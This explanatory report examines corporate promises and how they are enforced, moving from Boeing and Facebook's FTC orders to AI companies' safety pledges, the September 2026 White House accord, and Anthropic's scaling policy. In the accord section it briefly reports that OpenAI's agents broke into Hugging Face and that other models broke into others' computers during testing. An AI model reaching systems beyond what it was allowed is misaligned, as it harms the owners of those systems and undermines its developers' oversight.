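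Countries still approve aircraft separately. In early December 2026, Canada's regulator expected to approve the MAX 10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). Separate approval alone is weak evidence of distrust, because countries also reviewed one another's aircraft before the crashes.

Airlines have kept buying the MAX. In November, Boeing was trying to raise production from 42 jets a month to 47, and said the obstacle was delays in its wing shop rather than a lack of customers. But Airbus is the only other major supplier of large jets, and it has a long waiting list, so continued orders are weak evidence that airlines believe what Boeing tells them.

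Passengers' distrust is harder to trace in their behavior. After the door-plug failure, the travel site Kayak reported a jump in the use of a filter that hides flights on the 737 MAX. Using the filter takes more effort than answering a poll, but it doesn't show that someone avoided the plane. They may see that the alternative costs $200 more and book the MAX after all. Many other passengers never learn which model they will be flying on.

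### Whether supervision is enough

Supporters of delegation can point out that US passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, while manufacturers' employees did much of the approval work. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers deserve much of the credit, and nobody can compare this record with that of a similar country whose regulator checks everything itself. Still, the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general. In the supporters' view, the MAX was a failure of supervision, and the long review of the MAX-7 and the staged return of certificates are examples of proper supervision.

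Critics point out that Boeing deceived a regulator, promised prosecutors that it would reform, broke that promise and received another agreement without a conviction. Facebook's repeated breach of a privacy order raises a similar doubt about whether such penalties deter large companies. Boeing's fines now total $487.2 million, twice what it saved on training. By the earlier calculation, fines of that size would deter the original deception only if the chance of detection exceeded 50%, and before the crashes it was probably much lower.

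Both arguments are partly right, because the FAA and the Justice Department relied on different things. The FAA can inspect aircraft, compare Boeing's findings with its own and take back a single power within days if results worsen. It doesn't have to believe that Boeing has become more honest, but it does need inspectors who find the faults. Prosecutors accepted a promise about the company's culture, which is much harder to observe, and their main threat was a criminal conviction. Convicting one of the country's largest defence contractors could also hurt its workers, its customers and the government, which may be why prosecutors have been reluctant to do so.

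The Fifth Circuit confirmed that the government can refile the charge if Boeing breaches the 2025 agreement, which runs until at least May 2027 unless prosecutors end it early. But prosecutors chose to drop the same charge after the first breach, so Boeing has reason to doubt that they would take it to trial after a second.

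## Facebook's privacy promises and the law against deception

Boeing made its promise in a contract with prosecutors, but US law can also hold a company to a promise it made only to the public. No general federal law requires a website to publish a privacy policy, but if a company publishes a false one, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against it. State attorneys general can also sue companies, as California has sued OpenAI over its safeguards. Facebook, which renamed its parent company Meta in 2021, has faced both federal and state enforcers.

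### When a false promise counts as deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement by the FTC (1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

The FTC does not have to find a customer who was misled. It considers the overall impression, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. If reasonable people could read a claim in two ways, the seller is liable if either is false. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material.

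The Federal Trade Commission generally ignores puffery, which means obvious exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. It also leaves honest opinions alone if people understand their limits. But it did not excuse a seller for calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims easier to believe.

If a company sold household robots but had never sent one to an outside laboratory, the FTC's ability to act would depend largely on the wording of the company's website.

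| Wording | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fact: "An independent laboratory tests every robot before we sell it." | Deceptive. The claim is express, false and about safety. |
| Promise: "We will have an independent laboratory test every robot before we sell it." | Deceptive if the company never meant to do it, or left the promise on its website while selling untested robots. |
| Aspiration: "We aspire to the highest standards of safety." | Probably puffery, unless the rest of the page implies that someone tests the robots. |

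Breaking a promise is not in itself deception. The FTC's case would concern the customers who bought a robot while the promise was misleading. A company can therefore usually protect itself by announcing a revision before it changes its practices, but it can't always apply the revision to earlier customers. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' details, rented them out anyway, and then applied a weaker policy to details it had already collected.

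### What Facebook told its users

In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling people that they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. According to the FTC's summary of its eight-count complaint, Facebook had said that apps would see only the information they needed, when they could reach nearly all of a user's personal data. The FTC also alleged that when users limited a post to their friends, the apps those friends used could still collect it, and that Facebook falsely claimed to have certified the security of apps it labelled "Verified".

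Facebook settled without admitting wrongdoing. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. Hunton Privacy Blog's *Facebook Settles FTC Charges* (2011) lists the main terms. Facebook had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' express consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed, cut off access to deleted accounts within 30 days, run a privacy programme and have it assessed every two years.

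The FTC (2012) made the order final that August. This gave it the force of law, and each violation could cost Facebook up to $16,000, according to *Facebook Settles FTC Charges That It Deceived Consumers* (2011). The order attached a penalty to promises that Facebook had made voluntarily. The assessments were supposed to make a breach easier to detect.

Facebook's privacy promises did not protect users well. The researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends, and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The quiz collected data from as many as 87 million profiles. It exploited a weakness the FTC had described in 2011, which let an app collect data about people who had never used it if their friends had.

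Facebook learned in 2015 that Kogan had sold the data, and asked Cambridge Analytica to delete it. Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission* notes that Facebook appeared to have no way of checking that the data had been deleted. PwC, the firm Facebook paid for its assessments, nevertheless reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. After the public found out about the harvest in March 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook and that the company had not violated the order.

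In its account of the 2019 settlement, the FTC alleged that Facebook had given users and developers different messages. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop apps from collecting data about users' friends, but it separately told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year.

### Whether $5 billion could deter Facebook

Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the 2012 order. It also had to create an independent privacy committee on its board, accept an independent assessor and have Zuckerberg certify its compliance, as Open Markets Institute's *After the FTC Fails to Fix Facebook, Commissioner Chopra's Powerful Dissent* describes. The FTC's three Republicans voted for the settlement, and its two Democrats voted against it.

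In *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons*, the majority (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019) defended the settlement as far more than the FTC could expect to win after years in court. Chopra (2019) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that the violations followed directly from Facebook's business of tracking people and selling targeted advertising. The settlement left that business intact. According to a JD Supra summary, the dissent also objected to immunity for Facebook's executives and to letting the company decide how much privacy was appropriate.

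Chopra's argument about deterrence depended on comparing the fine with the gain. Law & Crime reproduces his point that the FTC's 2012 fine against Google was more than five times what Google had gained. If a fine is five times the gain, breaking a promise is profitable only when the chance of detection is below 20%. Nobody can do the same calculation for Facebook's $5 billion fine without an estimate of what Facebook gained. The fine was less than a quarter of the company's 2018 profit of $22 billion, so Facebook could afford it.

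The other dissenter, Rebecca Slaughter, wanted to take Facebook to court. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court* reports her view that the order would not restrict how Facebook collected or used data, and notes that the share price rose when news of the fine leaked. The rise is limited evidence that the fine was too light, because Facebook had told investors three months earlier to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, and the price may have risen because the uncertainty was over. Users did not punish Facebook much either, as its monthly users grew from 2.2 billion in early 2018 to more than 3 billion in 2023.

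In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the new order and had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app. It proposed to ban Meta from making money from data about minors. Meta called this a political stunt and challenged the FTC's power to change the settlement. The two sides were still arguing about this in November 2026, when Meta told a federal judge that his court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

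### New Mexico's $25 billion judgment

After losing the vote in 2019, Chopra told state attorneys general that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). New Mexico sued in 2021, and its lawyers relied partly on a 2010 article in which Zuckerberg wrote, "We do not and never will sell any of your information to anyone."

In September 2026 a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). The largest group of violations came from promises that Facebook made after the scandal. Facebook had promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who misused data and notify everyone affected, and the jury counted more than 18.1 million violations in this category, according to Hendricks's *Potential $219 billion penalty* (2026). A company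 that responds to a broken promise with new promises can therefore greatly increase its liability.

The judge found that state law justified a penalty of more than $219 billion but reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The reduced penalty is still by far the largest to come out of the scandal.

| Date | Who acted | Ground | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | FTC | Violating the 2012 order | $5 billion |
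| July 2019 | Securities and Exchange Commission | Misleading investors | $100 million |
| December 2022 | Users, in a class action | Sharing their data without consent | $725 million |
| August 2026 | Six other states | Cambridge Analytica claims | $459.2 million |
| October 2026 | New Mexico | Deceiving consumers | $25 billion |

The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations. For each misleading statement, the jury counted the Facebook users or New Mexico residents in its audience, and found 43.9 million violations in all. In a separate case about children's safety, another New Mexico jury had to count only the people under 18 who would have stayed off the platform, or who used it because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. It found 75,000 violations of the same law, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Final FOFCOL and Judgment of the Court*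 (2026). The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million.

Meta's lawyers disputed the broader count, saying the jury had not found that any New Mexican "heard or saw these statements, or was harmed by them", according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). They also said Meta does not sell user data, and argued for a penalty of no more than $3.45 billion. Meta calls the judgment a tax on speech and says it will win on appeal.

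If the judgment survives appeal, it will count against the FTC majority's prediction that a court would award much less than $5 billion. But Schuettler (2026) reports in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that the judgment came eight years after the scandal became public, and that Meta's shares rose 2% that day. Investors may expect an appeals court to reduce the award. Even the full $25 billion is only about 1.4% of Meta's market value.

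### When a badge marks the less trustworthy sites

Users could look for a badge from an organisation that had checked a website's promises, instead of judging the promises themselves. In 1999 the FTC endorsed these private "trust seals" as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year for certification.

The economist Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it, using SiteAdvisor data on about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed any downloads on an isolated computer to look for spyware.

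| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy | Sites without the seal that were untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to carry TRUSTe's seal. By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal should have lowered a visitor's confidence that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. Untrustworthy sites were still more likely to carry the seal when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

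Lax screening is a likely reason. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later found had sold 7.2 million users' details despite promising not to. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a badge and little trouble getting one, much like the heavier polluters that joined Responsible Care.

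The quality of TRUSTe's members also seems to have declined. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 members in January 2006. But Edelman had no old safety data, so he judged past members by how their sites behaved later.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely. Its members did better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and three bad sites are too few for a firm conclusion. Its screening was also slow. It had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

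TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. SiteAdvisor also measured spam and spyware, whereas TRUSTe mostly certified that sites disclosed how they used personal data. A site could therefore deserve its seal and still fail SiteAdvisor's test, but the seal would have misled visitors who took it as a general sign of safety. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

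In 2014 the certifier, TRUSTe, agreed to pay $200,000 over FTC allegations that it had told the public it rechecked its members every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times.

### False statements to investors

A misleading statement about privacy or safety can also be securities fraud. Under Rule 10b-5, investors who bought or sold shares can sue if the company misled them about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They must show that the company did so knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money because of it. For widely traded shares, courts presume reliance because the price reflects what the company has said publicly.

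Facebook's annual reports warned investors that someone could misuse users' data, when Facebook already knew that Kogan had. The Securities and Exchange Commission said the company had presented the risk as hypothetical for more than two years, and Facebook paid $100 million without admitting or denying the allegation. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over the same warnings and over statements that users controlled their data. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the issue.

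Courts excuse vague statements more readily in shareholder suits than the FTC does. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), an appeals court dismissed investors' claims over a health insurer's general statements about integrity and compliance with the law, calling one of them a textbook example of puffery. Judges usually reason that nobody can prove such statements false, and that reasonable investors ignore them because nearly every company makes them. Dismissing such claims also stops shareholders from turning every accident into a fraud case. But if everyone ignored these statements, companies would have little reason to keep making them.

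A company is much easier to sue for deception when its claims include concrete figures. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's claims about safety, including accident rates they said were false. The judge refused to dismiss the case on the grounds that the claims were puffery, and the parties settled for $265 million.

### Honest promises or vaguer ones

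A company can reduce its risk of liability by keeping its promises or by making fewer of them. It could check whether it deletes users' data on time or, more cheaply, replace "we delete your data within 30 days" with "we value your privacy".

There is some evidence that companies try to avoid liability for their commitments. TRUSTe sold certifications but prohibited users from relying on them, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman argues that certifiers are unlikely to offer guarantees voluntarily because they would have to pay for better checks, members' violations, or both. Fear of liability also made some Canadian chemical companies reluctant to sign their association's principles. Critics quoted by Common Dreams (2019) pointed out that Facebook could comply with the 2019 settlement and still rewrite its privacy policies whenever it liked.

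A 1995 change in securities law provides a more direct test. Congress protected companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turned out wrong, if the forecasts included meaningful warnings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies then issued more forecasts of sales and earnings, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had kept some of them from making forecasts. However, forecasts differ from safety promises because a company has much less control over its sales than over whether it tests a product.

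The evidence that liability makes companies more honest is thinner. Facebook spent years under an order that exposed it to fines, and both the FTC and the New Mexico jury concluded that it had kept misleading people. Lawsuits can change what a company does. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day on its apps, among other reforms, to settle claims that it had hidden evidence of harm to children. But the states negotiated those reforms after the alleged deception, so the threat of liability had not prevented it.

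Vague wording also does not always protect a company under consumer law. Zuckerberg's statement that "You have control over how your information is shared" set no deadline and named no procedure, yet the New Mexico judge treated Facebook's promise of control as a factual claim and called it false. Some customers also refuse to accept vague promises, as Ford did when it insisted on independent certification from its chemical suppliers, but ordinary Facebook users lacked the bargaining power to do the same.

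Lawmakers can prevent companies from staying silent by requiring them to disclose specific facts. Facebook did not have to write about privacy in a newspaper, but as a listed company it had to describe its main risks to investors every year. Regulators and shareholders later used those risk warnings against the company.

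## AI companies' pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

Federal law requires listed companies to describe their main risks to investors, but it does not require AI developers to tell the public how they test new models. Presidents of both parties have asked for promises instead. The Biden administration obtained the first set in July 2023, and the Trump administration obtained another in September 2026. Between those dates, Britain and South Korea collected a set at a summit in Seoul.

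### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the eight White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

The first two commitments concerned safety. Companies would "red-team" their models, which means having testers attack them to find out what harm they could do, and would share information about dangers with each other and with governments. The next two concerned security. Companies would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. They would also reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The last four concerned public trust. Companies would help people recognise AI-generated sound and images,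 report what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments were specific enough to check. Red-teaming had to cover five areas, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. Only staff whose jobs required it could have access to the model weights. Other commitments were goals with no specified action, such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children".

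The July text also covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one, so the promises also applied to companies that trailed the leaders. The White House never set up a way to monitor compliance, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

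Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. Each company's main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. It would also set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

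That promise is much firmer than anything in the White House text, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them. Signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders would help assess their compliance.

### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their promises by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase copied from the White House text, and gave a company one point for each indicator it had shown it met. Two of the researchers separately made each of the 480 scoring decisions and agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team then settled the rest. Wang's team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

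The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with four points (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies.

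| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% |

Anthropic, for example, scored 67% on model weights because it met two of the three indicators. It earned a point for keeping the weights in a secure environment because it described protections such as controls that require two people to act together. It earned another because its published safety policy indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats. It got no point for limiting access to staff who need it, because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention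 access to weights.

OpenAI and Microsoft also got two points out of three, Amazon and Google got one, and the other 11 companies got none. The average across the 16 companies is therefore about 17%. Palantir's zero is doubtful, because the score tables in the longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* give it all three points. That score would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies with no points.

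The study's main limitation is that it counts undisclosed compliance as no compliance. Anthropic, for example, may well restrict access to its weights without having disclosed it. Companies had promised to make information public only under the reporting commitment, and they have good reason not to tell potential thieves how they guard their weights. A score of zero on security therefore means outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its promise.

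Secrecy is a weaker excuse for some other commitments. Rewards for reporting flaws work only if people know about them, yet eight companies scored zero on that commitment too. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, work that companies seem to have little reason to do in secret.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang's team took companies' statements at face value, and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Companies whose AI doesn't generate sound or images received all four points for labelling them, as many points as Apple scored in total. Anthropic was one of those companies, and would have scored 77% instead of 80% without the four points.

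Even a perfect score would not show that the White House commitments had changed a company's behaviour. Every company met the indicator on reporting its models' capabilities, but companies also report capabilities to sell their models. Wang's team recommended that future commitments state what evidence would show that a company had kept them, fit each company's line of business, and require regular public reports.

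### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how safe their practices are, whether or not the companies pledged to follow them. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a questionnaire up to 3 June, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers then gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades.

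No company scored above C+ overall. Anthropic came first, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed. No company scored above C− on preparing for AI that could threaten human survival.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Some had added a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what rivals do. The reviewers also found that the same four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. One reviewer, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies had "backed away from earlier commitments" to release systems only with adequate safety measures.

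These companies announced their changes of policy, so none of them necessarily broke its word. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all promised in Seoul not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. That promise seems to have little force if a company may go ahead because a rival has done so. A company could correctly reply that the Seoul commitments let it set its own thresholds, but that is a weakness in what the governments accepted.

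According to the index, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a safety framework in June 2026, 16 months after the Seoul deadline. The institute recommended that Mistral, another Seoul signatory, publish a full one as well. The Seoul commitments included no penalties for companies that broke them.

When the institute published the summer 2025 edition of its index, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that it did not take account of all the company's safety work. The White House scores have the same problem, although the institute's questionnaire gives companies a chance to fill the gaps. The institute's reviewers also choose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so a company cannot see who marked it down or dispute the reasoning behind a particular grade.

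The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. An organisation that wants companies to stop is likely to judge a weakened pause pledge harshly, which is a reason to be careful with the letter grades, since they depend on opinion. The institute's position matters less for the finding that the pledges changed, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

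### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump and six technology executives signed a new pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and other developers had disclosed similar incidents. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI.

The pledge is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump published it on his social network as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). He prefers the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so the accord is not limited to machines that surpass people.

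The text takes up about a page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as their developers want, both in training and after release. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
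2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). They accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

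The third layer is the most important for outsiders, but its wording leaves a large gap. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work exactly as designed. Something similar may have happened in the chemical industry, where compulsory certification of members' management systems had no discernible effect on their emissions.

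The company also picks its auditor, and the four layers do not require it to publish the findings. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an auditing firm calls this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them.

### Comparing the accord with the 2023 pledges

| Subject | White House, 2023 | White House, 2026 |
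|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming of major public releases | Monitoring during training and after release |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying, bias | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that access systems in unintended ways |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help with red-teaming, and outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
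| Oversight inside the company | "Empowering trust and safety teams" | An internal checking team and an independent board committee |
| Sharing information | With companies and governments | Companies meet to set standards |
| Model weights | Secure storage, limited access, detection of insider threats | Not in the four layers |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limits and test results | Not in the four layers |
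| Labelling AI-generated content | Yes | Not in the four layers |
| Privacy, children and social benefits | Yes, in general terms | Not in the four layers |
| Relation to law | Lasts until regulation covers the same issues | May become law later |

The accord requires three separate groups to check whether a company's safeguards work, whereas in 2023 nobody had to. It also applies earlier in a model's development. The 2023 promise of red-teaming applied to public releases, but several of the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were still testing their models, so a company could have kept that promise in full and still had a model break into someone else's computers.

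The accord is weaker on openness. Members of the public could read a 2023-style report on a model's limits and compare it with their own experience, but under the accord the useful information goes to the board. Wang's team had recommended that the next set of commitments let the public verify them, yet the accord allows less public verification than the previous set did.

Five of the accord's six signatories also signed the 2023 commitments, which were meant to last until regulation replaced them, so their earlier promises still stand on subjects the new text omits. Meta and Nvidia, which scored zero on protecting model weights, are still committed to protecting them. The sixth signatory, xAI, never signed the 2023 pledges. It may also have the most work to do on the accord's second layer, since the institute's reviewers saw no evidence in June that it had a meaningful safety team.

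### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission.

The FTC may nevertheless be the agency best placed to hold the companies to their pledges. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had, that would be an express and false claim about safety. The accord itself is a weaker basis for an FTC case because it originally set no deadlines, so a company without an auditor could always say that it was looking for one.

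On 3 December, the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. From 1 January, outsiders can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that cannot do so will have missed a deadline it accepted. Oddly, minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before anyone has to say what minimum the auditors should hold them to.

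The accord has already affected legal trust, because the administration is relying on it in place of rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's formal adoption of self-regulation in response to a run of safety failures. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach, so a law may not come soon.

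Opinion outside government is divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but one that leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. It is too early to know what the public thinks of the accord, since Quinnipiac's poll on trust in AI companies' leaders came out only a day after the signing.

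In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks strong enforcement. By 4 December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted the principles.

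Anthropic and OpenAI have now signed all five sets of promises. Signing is weak evidence of sincerity, since even a careless company would have little reason to refuse a pledge with no penalty for breaking it. But it gives journalists and regulators more written promises to compare with what the companies do.

### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement, a standards body for advanced AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published their own plans. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three favoured independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about how large a part the government should play.

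FINRA is a private nonprofit that brokerage firms fund. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules, with penalties from fines to a ban from the industry. A similar body for AI is attractive because it could pay enough to hire people who understand the models, and could rewrite its tests much faster than Congress could amend a law.

But FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the commission could review the decision, because a private body may not use such power without government supervision.

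An AI standards body without legal authority would be more like Responsible Care in its early years. A developer that disliked a test result could resign from the body and keep selling its models. The organisation that Vinh Nguyen proposed, with authority from Congress, would be closer to FINRA. Pascal's objection to the accord would apply here too. Unless developers are liable for the harm they cause, they will compare the cost of a safeguard only with the penalty their own association is willing to impose.

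The small number of AI companies also makes self-regulation harder. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so expelling one hardly affects the industry. A self-regulatory body for AI might have half a dozen members that matter, all direct competitors, and each would help write the rules for the others. A strict rule could be meant to improve safety or to slow down a rival, and antitrust authorities would have trouble telling which.

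Expulsion would also be much harder to carry out, because barring OpenAI or Google from selling its best models would disrupt millions of customers, including government agencies. Prosecutors faced a similar problem with Boeing and twice settled for less than a conviction. The body would probably need smaller penalties that it could use, such as delaying one model's release until the developer fixed a particular fault. The FAA did something like this when it took back Boeing's power to certify individual aircraft but left the rest of the company's authority in place.

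## Anthropic's pause commitment and its 2026 revision

Anthropic signed all five sets of promises, but its best-known commitment is one it wrote for itself. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in which it said it would pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that contains no such commitment. The change mattered to the whole industry because 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

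### If a model is dangerous, then stop

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. Anthropic defined capability thresholds, the points at which a model could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each threshold, it set the safeguards that had to be ready. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models it had at the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher largely undefined because it did not yet know what more capable models would need.

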